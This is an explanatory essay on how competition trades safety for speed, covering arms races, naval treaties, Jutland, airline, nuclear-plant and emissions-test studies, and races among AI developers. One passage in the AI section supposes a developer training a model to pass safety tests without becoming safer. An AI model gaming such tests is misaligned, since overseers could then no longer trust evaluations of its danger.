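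The clearest evidence that a rule change can reduce the effort in a speed race comes from Arbitrum, a network for cryptocurrency transactions that used to process them strictly in order of arrival. Traders sent many copies of the same transaction, hoping one would arrive first. Arbitrum then began auctioning a 200-millisecond head start, which the winner keeps for a minute. Capponi and Zhu (2025), in *Auctioning Time to Mitigate Latency Races*, found that duplicate transactions fell and the network's revenue rose compared with similar networks. Unlike a batch auction, this system still rewards traders for being first, but more of the money they spend on it goes to the network and less to useless copies.

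*Minimalist Market Design* (2024) notes that major stock exchanges have not adopted frequent batch auctions. According to Budish, this is because an exchange that switched would win business only until its competitors copied it. None of them could then charge for speed, and competition has already pushed their trading fees close to zero. Each exchange therefore does better if they all keep the current system. He thinks that a legal requirement would certainly work, but that regulators might only need to persuade one exchange to go first.

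## Arms races between states

Rival states have no authority above them that can impose rules, as a regulator can on every stock exchange in a country. Each state has to guess whether a neighbour's new weapons are for attack or defence. As a result, a state that arms to protect itself makes others less safe, and they arm in response. The political scientist John Herz named this the security dilemma in 1950. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. A fleet that protects one country's trade, for example, can also blockade another's ports, whereas a minefield threatens only those who cross it.

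### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist who drove ambulances in the First World War, put this process into two equations. If x and y are the arms spending of two states, their rates of change are

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The coefficients k and l measure how strongly each state reacts to the other's arms, and a and b measure how much the expense of its own arms holds it back. The constants g and h stand for grievances, which would lead a state to arm even if its rival had no weapons. If g and h are both positive, spending settles when ab is greater than kl and otherwise grows without limit.

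Suppose two identical states each spend 30 on arms and adjust their budgets once a year, with a = 0.5 and g = 5. If k = 0.4, each state first adds 12 because of its rival's arms (k × 30), cuts 15 because of the expense (a × 30) and adds 5 because of its grievance (g), so its spending rises to 32. Later increases get smaller, and spending approaches 50. If k = 0.6, the first increase is 8, and each later increase is 10% larger than the one before.

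| Year | Spending by each state, k = 0.4 | Spending by each state, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 30 |
| 1 | 32 | 38 |
| 5 | 38 | 79 |
| 10 | 43 | 157 |
| 20 | 48 | 488 |

A productivity gain can turn a stable rivalry into a runaway one. When a state gets richer, or weapons become cheaper to make, the same arsenal strains its budget less, which lowers a. With k at 0.4, a drop in a from 0.5 to 0.45 doubles the level at which spending settles, from 50 to 100. If a falls to 0.4, spending never settles. Strong reactions can also drive spending down. Suppose a is 0.5, k is 0.6, and trade or friendship makes g negative, at −5. Two states that each spend 60 will then race, but two that each spend 40 will gradually disarm. A treaty that brought both below 50 could therefore reverse the race.

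Richardson tested his theory on the years before the First World War. The combined military budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913, and the yearly increases grew almost exactly as his equations predict for an unstable race. But four increases are very little evidence, and he left out Britain. The equations also don't account for governments that see where a race is heading. Richardson accepted this, and said the equations described what people would do if they didn't stop to think.

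### Battleships before 1914

Britain and Germany were competing at sea in the same years. In 1906 Britain completed HMS *Dreadnought*, which had ten 12-inch guns when most battleships had four, and turbines that made it faster than any other battleship. It made older battleships nearly obsolete, including Britain's own, so Germany could compete from a more equal start. Both sides cared about relative strength. Britain, which imported much of its food, wanted more ships than any likely enemy, while Germany wanted a fleet large enough to make Britain afraid of fighting it.

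Navies used better engineering to build larger ships. *Dreadnought* cost about £1.8 million, and the battleships that Britain began in 1912 cost roughly £3 million each. The British naval budget rose from about £32 million in 1906 to a planned £50 million or more in 1914. In 1909, when many people feared that Germany was building faster than it admitted, ministers who had been arguing over whether to order four ships or six ordered eight. Britain spent much more to keep its lead, and at the outbreak of war it had roughly 30 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers, while Germany had fewer than 20.

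Britain didn't have to cut other spending to pay for its naval race with Germany. Its 1909 budget raised taxes on the rich to fund both battleships and old-age pensions. Germany's central government had fewer taxes to draw on and needed a large army against France and Russia. From 1912 it gave the army priority, and the race had slowed before the First World War began.

### The battlecruisers lost at Jutland

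Battlecruisers carried guns as large as a battleship's but had thinner armour, which made them faster. At the Battle of Jutland on 31 May 1916, German shells blew up three British battlecruisers, *Indefatigable*, *Queen Mary* and *Invincible*. More than 3,300 of their crew died and about 30 survived.

One explanation is that the crews had traded safety for rate of fire. The guns used a propellant called cordite, which was kept in magazines deep inside the ship. Doors and hatches between the magazines and the guns were supposed to stop a fire from spreading down. But officers believed that the ship that fired faster would win, so crews left doors open and stacked charges outside the magazine, within easy reach. A shell that burst in a turret could then set off a trail of cordite leading to the magazine. The historian Nicholas Lambert argued in 1998 that these habits, more than the design of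 the ships, caused the losses.

The survival of HMS *Lion* supports him. Her chief gunner, Alexander Grant, had restored the safety rules before the battle. A shell wrecked one of her turrets and the fire killed most of the men working below it, but the crew had shut the magazine doors and flooded the magazine, and the ship survived. Grant later wrote that his rules hadn't slowed the guns. If he was right, the other crews had accepted a deadly risk for almost no gain in firing speed.

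Other historians put more weight on the ships or the cordite. An older explanation is that the armour was too thin to keep shells out. John Campbell, in his 1986 study of the battle, emphasised that British cordite tended to explode, whereas German propellant only burned. Fires gutted turrets on several German ships but did not destroy the ships. These causes may have combined, since an open door is more dangerous when the propellant behind it is likely to explode.

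Thin armour and open doors both sacrificed protection for an advantage in battle, though naval architects chose thin armour deliberately and crews gradually got into the habit of leaving doors open. Britain had more ships than Germany, so its crews had room to fire a little more slowly. They gave up their safety margin anyway because they believed that firing speed would decide the battle.

### The Washington Naval Treaty

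After the war the United States, Britain and Japan began another round of battleship building. They ended it in February 1922 with the Washington Naval Treaty, which France and Italy also signed. The treaty allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The five countries also agreed, with a few exceptions, to build no new battleships or battlecruisers for ten years, and they scrapped many that were already afloat or under construction.

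Like Schelling's helmet rule, the treaty let each navy save money without falling behind. The American navy spent about $650 million in the 1921 financial year and about $330 million in 1923, though much of that drop came from winding down after the war. Japan's navy took nearly a third of the national budget in 1921 and roughly half that share by the mid-1920s. Governments could check the main limits fairly easily, because a battleship takes years to build and is hard to hide.

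The competition then shifted to cruisers, which are smaller warships. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but it didn't limit their number. Navies that had been content with smaller cruisers started building up to the limit, and some secretly went over it. A conference at Geneva in 1927 failed to agree on numbers, partly because Britain wanted 70 cruisers to protect its trade routes. Three years later the London Naval Treaty allowed the United States 18 cruisers with 8-inch guns, Britain 15 and Japan 12.

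Cigarette companies also moved their money when they lost television advertising, but they were soon spending more than before. The navies' shift to cruisers was less costly. One of Britain's new cruisers cost about £2 million, while the battleship *Nelson*, which the treaty specifically allowed, cost £7.5 million. The cruisers' eight-inch guns were also a poor substitute for the battleship's 16-inch guns.

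Japan gave notice that it would leave, and the limits expired at the end of 1936. From the start, many Japanese officers had resented a rule that kept their navy in third place.

### Military spending as a share of output

Military rivalry has not absorbed most of the growth in the American economy. The United States spent about 14% of its output on defence in 1953, at the end of the Korean War. The share was 9% in 1968, during the Vietnam War, 6% in 1986 and about 3% in 1999. It rose above 4.5% during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, and was 3.1% in 2025 according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026), which counts military spending slightly differently.

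Adjusted for inflation, American output was about eight times as large in 2025 as in 1953. For every 100 units the country produced in 1953, 14 went to defence. By 2025 it produced about 800, of which 25 went to defence, so defence took less than 2% of the extra output. That share is lower because 1953 was a wartime peak. Measured from the low point in 1999, the share is still only a little over 3%.

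The Soviet Union tried to match American forces with a smaller economy. The CIA estimated in the 1980s that the Soviet military took 15% to 17% of the country's output, though Soviet statistics were too unreliable for anyone to be sure. Soviet citizens gave up far more for the race than Americans did. Conversable Economist's *Snapshots of global defense spending* (2026) describes how world military spending fell, even in absolute terms, after the Soviet Union collapsed. The threat had shrunk, and governments didn't put all the money into competing with new rivals.

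Recent figures suggest the opposite. World military spending rose from 2.2% of output in 2016 to 2.5% in 2025, the highest share since 2009 according to Arab News' *Global military spending rises 2.9 percent despite US decline over Ukraine freeze* (2026). After inflation, military spending rose by 41%. Together these figures imply that world output grew by about a quarter and that roughly 4% of the growth went to armed forces. That is more than the 2.2% of output they received in 2016, but almost all of the growth still went to other uses.

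Military spending grew in both China and Europe, but only in Europe did it rise as a share of output. China's spending rose by 62% over the same period but stayed at an estimated 1.7% of output, because the economry grew about as fast. The two-rival model gives the same pattern when the desire for rank is fixed. The share rose from 1.1% to 2.3% in Germany and from 1.9% to 4.5% in Poland. This looks more like the case in which rank becomes more attractive, since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made weakness seem much more dangerous.

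The war has also crowded out other spending in Russia. Military spending made up 20% of all government spending in 2025, the highest share SIPRI has recorded for the country. Since 2022 the civilian part of the social policy budget has steadily fallen, while the part connected with the military has grown.

Even when military spending is a small share of output, rivalry between states can absorb much of the productivity gain within the military. A modern fighter aircraft can do far more than one from 1953, but so can the missiles it has to survive. Engineers may have made weapons many times more capable without making either side safer, while the rest of the economy kept most of its own gains. Spending figures can rule out the claim that rivalry between states absorbs all productivity gains, but they don't measure how much security the money bought.

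### Locks and hotlines

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. The following June, the two governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter line. They used it during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967 to explain what their fleets were doing. The line cost very little and gave neither side a military advantage.

The United States fitted nuclear weapons with locks, called permissive action links, so that nobody could set them off without a code. President Kennedy ordered the locks for American weapons in Europe in 1962. American officials then described the idea in public, partly hoping the Soviet Union would adopt it. A Soviet officer who launched a missile without permission could have killed millions of Americans, so the United States had a selfish reason to want Soviet weapons to be safe. Knowing how to lock warheads also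 didn't help Soviet engineers build better ones.

Rivals can share a safety measure when each would suffer from the other's accident and the measure doesn't help the other win. In the two-rival model, each side's safety spending would then benefit both. That gives each a reason to help with the other's precautions, though each may also hope the other will pay for them.

Even in these conditions, commanders worried about delay. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that the Air Force kept the launch codes for its Minuteman missiles set to eight zeros until the 1970s so that crews could fire quickly. The Air Force has denied this. If Blair was right, officers had effectively disabled a safeguard to save time. The hotline and the locks did little to slow the arms race. The world's stock of nuclear warheads kept growing until 1986, when it reached about 70,000.

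### RAND's model of the AI race

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) of the research organisation RAND, applies similar reasoning to AGI, meaning AI that could replace human thinking in most or all work of economic or military importance. In the model, two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one, which takes resources away from reducing risk. The country that develops AGI first receives A, and the other receives a smaller benefit, B. If either country accelerates, both lose an amount c, which represents dangers such as misuse or loss of control. When only one accelerates, the slower country has a probability x, below one half, of finishing first.

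A country that accelerates alone raises its expected benefit by (0.5 − x)(A − B). If that gain is greater than c, each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at the baseline pace. This is a prisoner's dilemma, as in Frank's arms race. If c is greater, neither country wants to accelerate first, but each will still accelerate if it expects the other to.

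Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is one quarter, so that accelerating alone is worth 20 before the cost.

| Choices | Payoffs when c is 10 | Payoffs when c is 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the baseline pace | 60 each | 60 each |
| One accelerates | 70 for the faster, 30 for the slower | 50 for the faster, 10 for the slower |
| Both accelerate | 50 each | 30 each |

When c is 10, a country gains by breaking an agreement to go slowly, because it gets 70 instead of 60. Trust and inspection matter because inspectors have to catch cheats, and there must be a penalty for cheating. When c is 30, a country that breaks the agreement gets only 50, so it has no reason to do so unless it believes the other country is already accelerating. Then it will accelerate too and get 30 instead of 10. Trust and inspection matter here as well, but inspectors mainly have to reassure two countries that would both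 prefer to go slowly.

The second result depends on the assumption that the danger is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, so a country that joins the race adds nothing to the risk. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among the model's limits. Suppose instead that c is 30 when one country accelerates and 60 when both do. A country whose rival has accelerated then gets 0 if it follows and 10 if it doesn't. It therefore stays at the baseline pace, and with these numbers neither country would ever race.

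In another version, the countries keep collecting smaller benefits from AI until AGI arrives. If neither can react to the other, slow development is stable when

((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F

Here p is the chance that a round passes without AGI, C is what a country earns in a round when both go slowly, and F is what it earns by accelerating alone. With c at 10, the second bracket equals 10. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, C has to exceed F by at least 1.1. If the chance is 50%, C has to exceed F by at least 10. This condition may be hard to meet, since a country that accelerates alone will probably have better products to sell.

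Cooperation is easier if each country can see what the other does and can respond to a speed-up by speeding up permanently. When AGI is far enough away, this threat can sustain cooperation as long as both countries do better by going slowly together than by racing together. The threat weakens as AGI gets closer, because AGI may arrive before either country can carry it out.

Abraham and colleagues don't estimate A, B or c, so their model can't show which game the United States and China are playing. They also assume that the two countries are alike, that they agree about the danger and that one of them will certainly develop AGI. But leaders' beliefs about the danger matter. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that President Trump has said "whoever wins AI, wins". The remark implies a large gap between A and B. Thorbecke also notes that a Chinese policy document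 from September 2026 lists loss of control among the risks of AI. Leaders in both countries could accept that danger and still race if they thought the prize was large enough.

### Talks between the United States and China

The American and Chinese governments held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, according to Roytburg (2026) in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. Xi Jinping then visited Washington for a summit that ended without a formal agreement on AI (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*), but both governments published statements about what they had agreed. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one calls AI "super intelligence". Both provide for a continuing dialogue on risks and benefits, with another meeting by November, and a channel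 for communicating about AI incidents.

The channel resembles the hotline of 1963, but in September it was only a plan. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it wasn't clear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. The two militaries also promised to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), but that memorandum concerns military crises in general.

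The evidence for what the leaders agreed in November is weaker. Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" when they met in Shenzhen on November 19, but he gave no details. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), doesn't mention joint guardrails. In its only sentence on AI, Xi calls for the two countries to coordinate on safety risks and keep AI under human control. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump also warned at the talks that regulation could hamper innovation.

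The most specific claim comes from Scott Bessent, the American Treasury secretary, who said in a television interview the next day that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xinhua's account of the meeting doesn't include this either. Bessent referred to both "any military decisions" and "major military actions", and the second phrase would leave out smaller attacks. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work.

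Such a rule would be much harder to check than the limits on battleships. A naval attaché could count hulls in a shipyard, but an outside observer can't easily tell whether a person approved an attack or only watched a machine carry it out. Human approval also takes time, and a commander who expects the enemy to skip it has the same temptation to trade safety for speed as the gun crews at Jutland. But both countries would suffer if a machine started a war by mistake, and that kind of shared danger made the hotline and the locks possible.

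None of these arrangements limits how fast either country develops AI. Bessent said in the same interview that the agreement on military decisions had nothing to do with competition, and that American companies needed to keep their lead. Four days earlier, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in data centres abroad that Chinese companies rent. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

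## Quality and safety under competition in science, aviation, nuclear power and vehicle testing

We can't tell from three lost battlecruisers how often competition makes people careless, but protein structures, airline accidents, reactor faults and vehicle tests are numerous enough for researchers to compare people under strong and weak competition. Competition seems to have lowered the quality of protein research and led garages to pass polluting cars, but there is no sign that it made American nuclear plants less safe.

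### The race to publish protein structures

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, which helps other scientists design drugs. They grow crystals of a protein, pass X-rays through them and fit a model to the data. If they spend more time, they get a better structure, but they also raise the risk that another team will publish first and take most of the credit.

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, tested whether this pressure leads to worse work. They used the Protein Data Bank, a public archive with objective scores for each structure, such as the finest detail that the data reveal. Teams often work in secret, so nobody can count the rivals during a race, and the researchers instead predicted which proteins would attract them. For 20,434 newly solved proteins, they predicted how often other scientists would cite the structure in its first three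 years, using facts known in advance, including the protein's type, its source organism and the number of earlier papers about it.

The prediction explains only about 18% of the variation in citations, but proteins at the 90th percentile of the ranking had about a 10% chance of being in a race between teams, compared with 6% at the 10th percentile. Scientists finished promising structures about two and a half months sooner than unpromising ones, which typically took 1.8 years. The promising structures were also 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality, roughly the gap between an average structure and one at the 25th percentile.

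The gap shrank by only about a tenth when Hill and Stein adjusted for a protein's size, which strongly predicts quality, in case important proteins are harder to work with. Most of the gap also remained when they compared projects by the same team leader, in case careless scientists prefer important proteins.

Structural-genomics groups, whose job is to fill gaps in the archive, provide a better check. Many are publicly funded, and they published papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other scientists, so they had less to fear from rivals. They spent longer on promising proteins than on unpromising ones, and the quality of their structures fell much less as a protein's promise rose. The decline was 0.4 standard deviations larger for other scientists, which Hill and Stein regard as a cautious estimate of the effect of competition. In a separate survey experiment, researchers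 worked faster and made fewer quality checks when they believed a project was very competitive.

The reward for winning doesn't have to be enormous. Hill and Stein (2023) found in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* that winners got more attention, but teams that lost a race were only 2.6% less likely to publish.

The best version of each structure that later teams deposited closed about three quarters of the gap in quality between the first version and what scientists free of competition would probably have produced. But the first improvement took 3.1 years on average to appear. A second team usually needs new crystals and new data, and solving a structure costs about $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971.

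The upper figure is probably much too high, because it counts every repeat of a structure, including more than 30,000 that didn't improve on the original. Even the lower figure assumes that nobody would have made the improvements without the race, but some teams would surely have returned to important proteins as their equipment got better. The estimate also leaves out the benefit of having a first version a few months earlier.

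### Airline profits and accidents

A poor protein structure wastes money but rarely endangers anyone, whereas mistakes in aviation can kill. Many people expected competition to cause more of these mistakes after Congress began deregulating American airlines' fares and routes in 1978. McKenzie, in *Making Sense of the Airline Safety Debate*, quotes a lawyer who wrote in 1990 that intense price competition had harmed safety.

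Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. If airlines spend spare money on safety, they should have more accidents after a financially bad year. Rose compared each airline's accident rate with its operating margin (the share of revenue left after operating costs) the year before. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with a 7.4% lower accident rate, or 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

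Good managers might both earn profits and prevent crashes, which would produce this pattern even if money had no effect on safety. But the link became stronger when Rose compared each airline only with itself over time. It was clearest at smaller airlines, where each extra percentage point of margin was associated with 2% to 3% fewer accidents. The largest airlines showed no clear effect. Accidents are too rare to establish this difference with confidence, but it is clearer in reports of less serious incidents between 1981 and 1986.

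These results support the idea that slack protects safety. An airline short of cash can postpone maintenance or keep old aircraft in service, and passengers may not notice for years. An airline near bankruptcy also has less to lose from a crash. Rose couldn't separate these explanations. She suggests that large airlines may have had less freedom to economise because federal inspectors watched them more closely, and less need to do so because they could raise money more easily.

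Rose's 1990 data nevertheless show no increase in risk after airlines were deregulated in 1978, and accident rates fell by about 7% a year across the whole period. In a separate review, she explains that people had expected an increase because airlines that couldn't compete on price had competed on service, so lower fares might reduce the kinds of quality that passengers can't see.

The two findings are compatible because profits have only a modest effect on accidents. Rose's main estimate implies that if deregulation had cut every airline's margin by five percentage points, accidents would have risen by about 5%. The downward trend in accidents would have offset that increase within a year, and such a small increase would be hard to detect. Federal safety rules also stayed in force, since Congress had deregulated only fares and routes.

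A later study by Madsen of 133 airlines from 1990 to 2007 found that they were safest when their finances were either much better or much worse than in the recent past, according to Brigham Young University. More money therefore doesn't always bring more safety. An airline close to its profit target may be the most tempted to trim maintenance, because a small saving can decide whether it reaches the target. Close rivals in a race have a similar temptation, because saving a little time can decide who wins.

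### Nuclear plants in competitive markets

American utilities traditionally sold electricity at prices that regulators set to cover their costs. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, many states opened power generation to competition, and utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent companies whose revenue depended on market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety.

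*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared nuclear reactors that were sold and left price regulation with those that stayed under it. After the sales, the reactors had fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions and fewer unplanned changes in power, which are a sign of malfunction, and their workers received less radiation. The plants also generated much more electricity, which could have exposed them to more accidents.

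Hausman's explanation is that an unsafe plant loses money because it stands idle. Reactors are expensive to build but cheap to run, so almost every hour of operation earns money. Suppose a 1,000-megawatt reactor sells each megawatt-hour for $30 more than it costs to produce. A one-day shutdown would cost its owner $720,000 on top of any repairs, and a 30-day shutdown would cost $21.6 million. A utility whose regulated prices covered its costs had less reason to worry about such losses. Competition therefore gave owners more reason to do the maintenance that kept a plant both running and safe.

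The improvement is disputed. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they considered errors in the data and methods and found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns. The effect was no longer statistically significant when they excluded 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019), in *Comment*, replied to their criticisms. The safest conclusion is that competition did no measurable harm.

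Meltdowns are too rare to measure, and small faults predict them imperfectly. Hausman points out that the law limits an owner's liability after a catastrophe, which leaves owners with too little reason to prevent one. Her mechanism also depends on a regulator that can close an unsafe plant. Without one, the same $720,000 a day would tempt an owner to keep a damaged reactor running. Owners who expect to close a plant soon may also skip repairs, because they have little future income to protect.

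### Garages that pass polluting cars

New York State requires emissions tests for cars and leaves most of the testing to private garages. The state fixes the price at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so a garage can attract customers by passing their cars but not by charging less. A loyal customer may spend more than $2,000 a year on servicing and repairs, so a garage has a good reason to be lenient.

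*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the following year. Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points, after adjusting for the car's model, age and mileage. Only 7% of cars failed, so each additional competitor reduced failures by roughly 1 in 80.

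Several comparisons suggest that garages were competing through leniency. Garages that tested only fleet vehicles, such as a city's own cars, had no customers to lose, and their pass rates didn't rise when there were more garages nearby. Competition also didn't raise pass rates for luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to shop around. New garages, most of which closed within two years, responded to competition about four times as strongly as established ones.

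The rules of the test also mattered. A mechanic can erase the faults stored in a car's computer, but this also resets several indicators that take a lot of driving to restore. The rules allowed two unset indicators on cars from model years 1996 to 2000 but only one on later cars, which made it harder to pass later cars this way. Each extra competitor raised the pass rate of the older cars by about 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on the newer ones. The slightly stricter test seems to have removed most of the effect of competition, although newer cars also need less help to pass, which may explain part of the difference.

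The state carried out nearly 7,000 audits of its garages in 2010 and revoked or suspended 175 licences, but leniency continued. A stricter standard also does little if inspectors can get round it. *Discretion and manipulation by experts* (Pierce and Snyder) found that when a state tightened its emissions limits, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately.

The workers Frank describes give up some of their own safety for higher pay. A lenient emissions test suits both the motorist and the garage, but other people breathe most of the pollution. Competition gives customers more of what they want, which in this market is lenient testing that harms others.

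### When competition rewards care

These cases differ in whether customers can recognise safety, whether carelessness hurts the firm, who inspects the work and whether being first brings an advantage.

| Case | What customers want and can see | Cost of carelessness to those responsible | Outside checks | Reward for being first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structures | Scientists want quality and can see the scores after publication | Small | Public quality scores | Large enough to cause haste |
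| Airlines | Passengers want safety but can rarely judge it | High after a crash | Federal inspectors | Small |
| Nuclear plants | Buyers of electricity can't tell plants apart | High, through lost output | A regulator that can close plants | Almost none |
| Vehicle tests | Many motorists want a lenient test | Small, unless auditors catch the garage | State audits of a test that is easy to manipulate | Almost none |

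Customers can reward safety only if they can see it. Savage, in a book chapter on airlines, calls safety arguably the most important quality of air travel, yet finds that airlines rarely compete on it openly. One reason may be that passengers can't learn from experience which of two airlines is safer. At 3.42 accidents per million departures, a passenger who takes ten flights a year would be in an accident about once every 29,000 years on average, and most accidents kill nobody. Insurers and employees know more, so a careless airline may have to pay higher premiums and wages.

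Reputation and liability give a company reasons to be careful even when customers can't judge its precautions. But liability gives it too little reason if the damage could exceed everything the company owns. Suppose a company worth $100 billion has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. Removing the risk is worth $10 billion to the public but only $1 billion to the shareholders, who can't lose more than the company is worth. Economists call such a company judgment-proof. Competition can make the problem worse by reducing profits, because a less profitable company is usually worth less and so has less to lose.

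The race to publish protein structures shows that making quality visible doesn't always prevent rushed work. Other scientists can look up a structure's quality scores, but by then the first team has its publication. When speed is rewarded, every extra week of checking puts a team's reward at risk, even if everyone would prefer careful work.

### Whether richer societies buy more safety

Productivity gains can increase both the demand for safety and the resources available for it. In *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending* (2007), the economists Robert Hall and Charles Jones argue that people devote a larger share of their income to staying alive as they get richer. A third car adds less enjoyment than the first, while an extra year of life gives people more time to enjoy everything they own.

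This effect can be strong. Suppose a person who consumes an amount c in a year gets a value of 5 − 1/c from that year. One more unit of consumption then adds about 1/c², so an extra year of life is worth 5c² − c units of consumption. That is 4 units when c is 1, or four times a year's consumption, and 18 units when c is 2, or nine times.

Health spending in the United States rose from about 5% of output in 1950 to about 15% in 2000, and Hall and Jones thought the best share might exceed 30% by the middle of this century. Growing wealth is one possible cause of the increase, along with wider insurance coverage and high prices for treatment. But their argument that richer people devote a larger share of spending to health weakens any prediction that a richer society will neglect safety merely because it also cares about rank. In the two-rival model, doubling a rival's budget raises its safety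 spending from 25 to 50 if the weight on its own safety stays at 1, and to 80 if the weight rises to 2.

However, people mostly buy safety for themselves and their families. A richer motorist may pay for better brakes and still look for a garage that overlooks exhaust emissions. Greater wealth protects other people mainly if richer voters demand stricter rules, or if customers and employees refuse to deal with companies that endanger others. A company that has already earned a billion dollars values the next dollar of profit just as much, so growth doesn't give it the same reason to become more cautious.

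### AI developers under the same conditions

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reviews how competition, liability and insurance affect precautions, and applies the results to frontier AI. Trout expects market forces to work better for small risks and for accidents involving a company's own products than for catastrophes that harm outsiders. The article's case for insurance deserves some caution because Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, though the company didn't fund the research.

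This distinction fits AI well. Customers can switch developers when they notice faults, but they see little of the work that protects other people, and some will want fewer precautions. If one model refuses a request, the user may try another, just as a motorist tries another garage. Competition could therefore make AI more reliable for its users while weakening the safeguards that protect everyone else.

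An AI developer would bear some of the losses from its own carelessness, but perhaps not enough to make it careful. Damages from a catastrophe could exceed its assets. Trout also argues that an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island, the American reactor that partly melted down in 1979, would hurt the whole industry's reputation. The developer would then share the losses with its rivals but keep the benefit of having moved faster.

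The mechanism that protected nuclear plants applies only partly to frontier AI models. A frontier model, like a reactor, is expensive to build and earns money while it is running, so a fault that forces it offline is costly. But a reactor can run for decades, while a rival may overtake a model within months. The developer of an ageing model, like the owner of a plant that will soon close, has little future income to protect. A dangerous model may also keep earning money if its faults harm only outsiders and nobody orders the developer to withdraw it.

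AI development also rewards speed. Trout describes a race for market share that threatens companies' survival and distorts what they spend on research. Structural biologists hurried for much smaller rewards. Safety research has high upfront costs, and rivals can use many of its results, so each developer has a reason to let others pay for it. Developers can correct many faults after release, as later scientists corrected poor structures, but they can't reliably recall a model that people have downloaded.

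If AI developers behave like airlines, those with low profits are the most likely to cut precautions. Large profits wouldn't remove the danger entirely, because a rich company slightly behind a competitor may still think that spending a few weeks on testing would make it lose.

Inspection can offset some of these pressures, but only if inspectors can recognise danger and act on it. The nuclear regulator could close an unsafe plant. New York's auditors could punish garages, but the vehicle test was easy to manipulate. Tests for dangerous AI are newer than nuclear inspections or vehicle tests, and a developer under pressure might train a model to pass them without making it much safer.

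Insurers could do some of the checking. An insurer that has to pay for accidents has a reason to audit its clients, demand precautions and fund safety research. But insurance also reduces what the client loses in an accident, and insurers, like the garages, may be afraid of losing the customers they are supposed to check. Trout notes that critics have documented insurers who charged too little to win business or encouraged clients to comply only superficially.

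Trout proposes a single specialised insurer to cover the major developers against catastrophes, which would probably require a law obliging them to buy the insurance. This insurer would have no competitors to undercut. Trout would prefer the developers to own it jointly, so that each would help to pay for the others' accidents and have a reason to insist that the others take care. But the developers might also agree to set themselves lenient standards, especially for harms so large that the insurer could never pay for them in full.

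## Models and an experiment on AI developers who trade safety for speed

An AI developer has more to fear from its own carelessness than a garage that passes polluting cars does, because a large enough disaster would ruin the developer, its rivals and everyone else. Economists and game theorists have built several models of whether this shared danger would make developers careful, and two researchers have run an experiment in which paid volunteers competed in a simplified race.

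### A narrow lead leaves little room for safety

Most of these models build on *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In that paper's model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, which is how fast it could work without precautions, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its speed is its capability minus its safety. The fastest team wins, and its level of safety is the probability that its AI causes no disaster.

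Armstrong and colleagues use a number they call enmity to measure how much a team minds losing to a rival. At 0, a team is just as happy for a rival to win safely as to win itself. At 1, it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which uses the same set-up, gives two reasons why enmity between companies might be low. Being first may bring only a small advantage, or a disaster may threaten an economy that all the companies depend on.

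Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, and enmity is 1. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, its speed is 0.4, and the other team can win by lowering its safety to just under 0.3. To be secure, the leader must cut its safety to 0.2, which raises its speed to 0.7, the most the other team can reach with no precautions. The leader then wins, but with an 80% chance of disaster. If enmity is 0.5, the leader can raise its safety to 0.4, because the other team would rather lose to a fairly careful leader than win with a much more dangerous AI. In general, the winner's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

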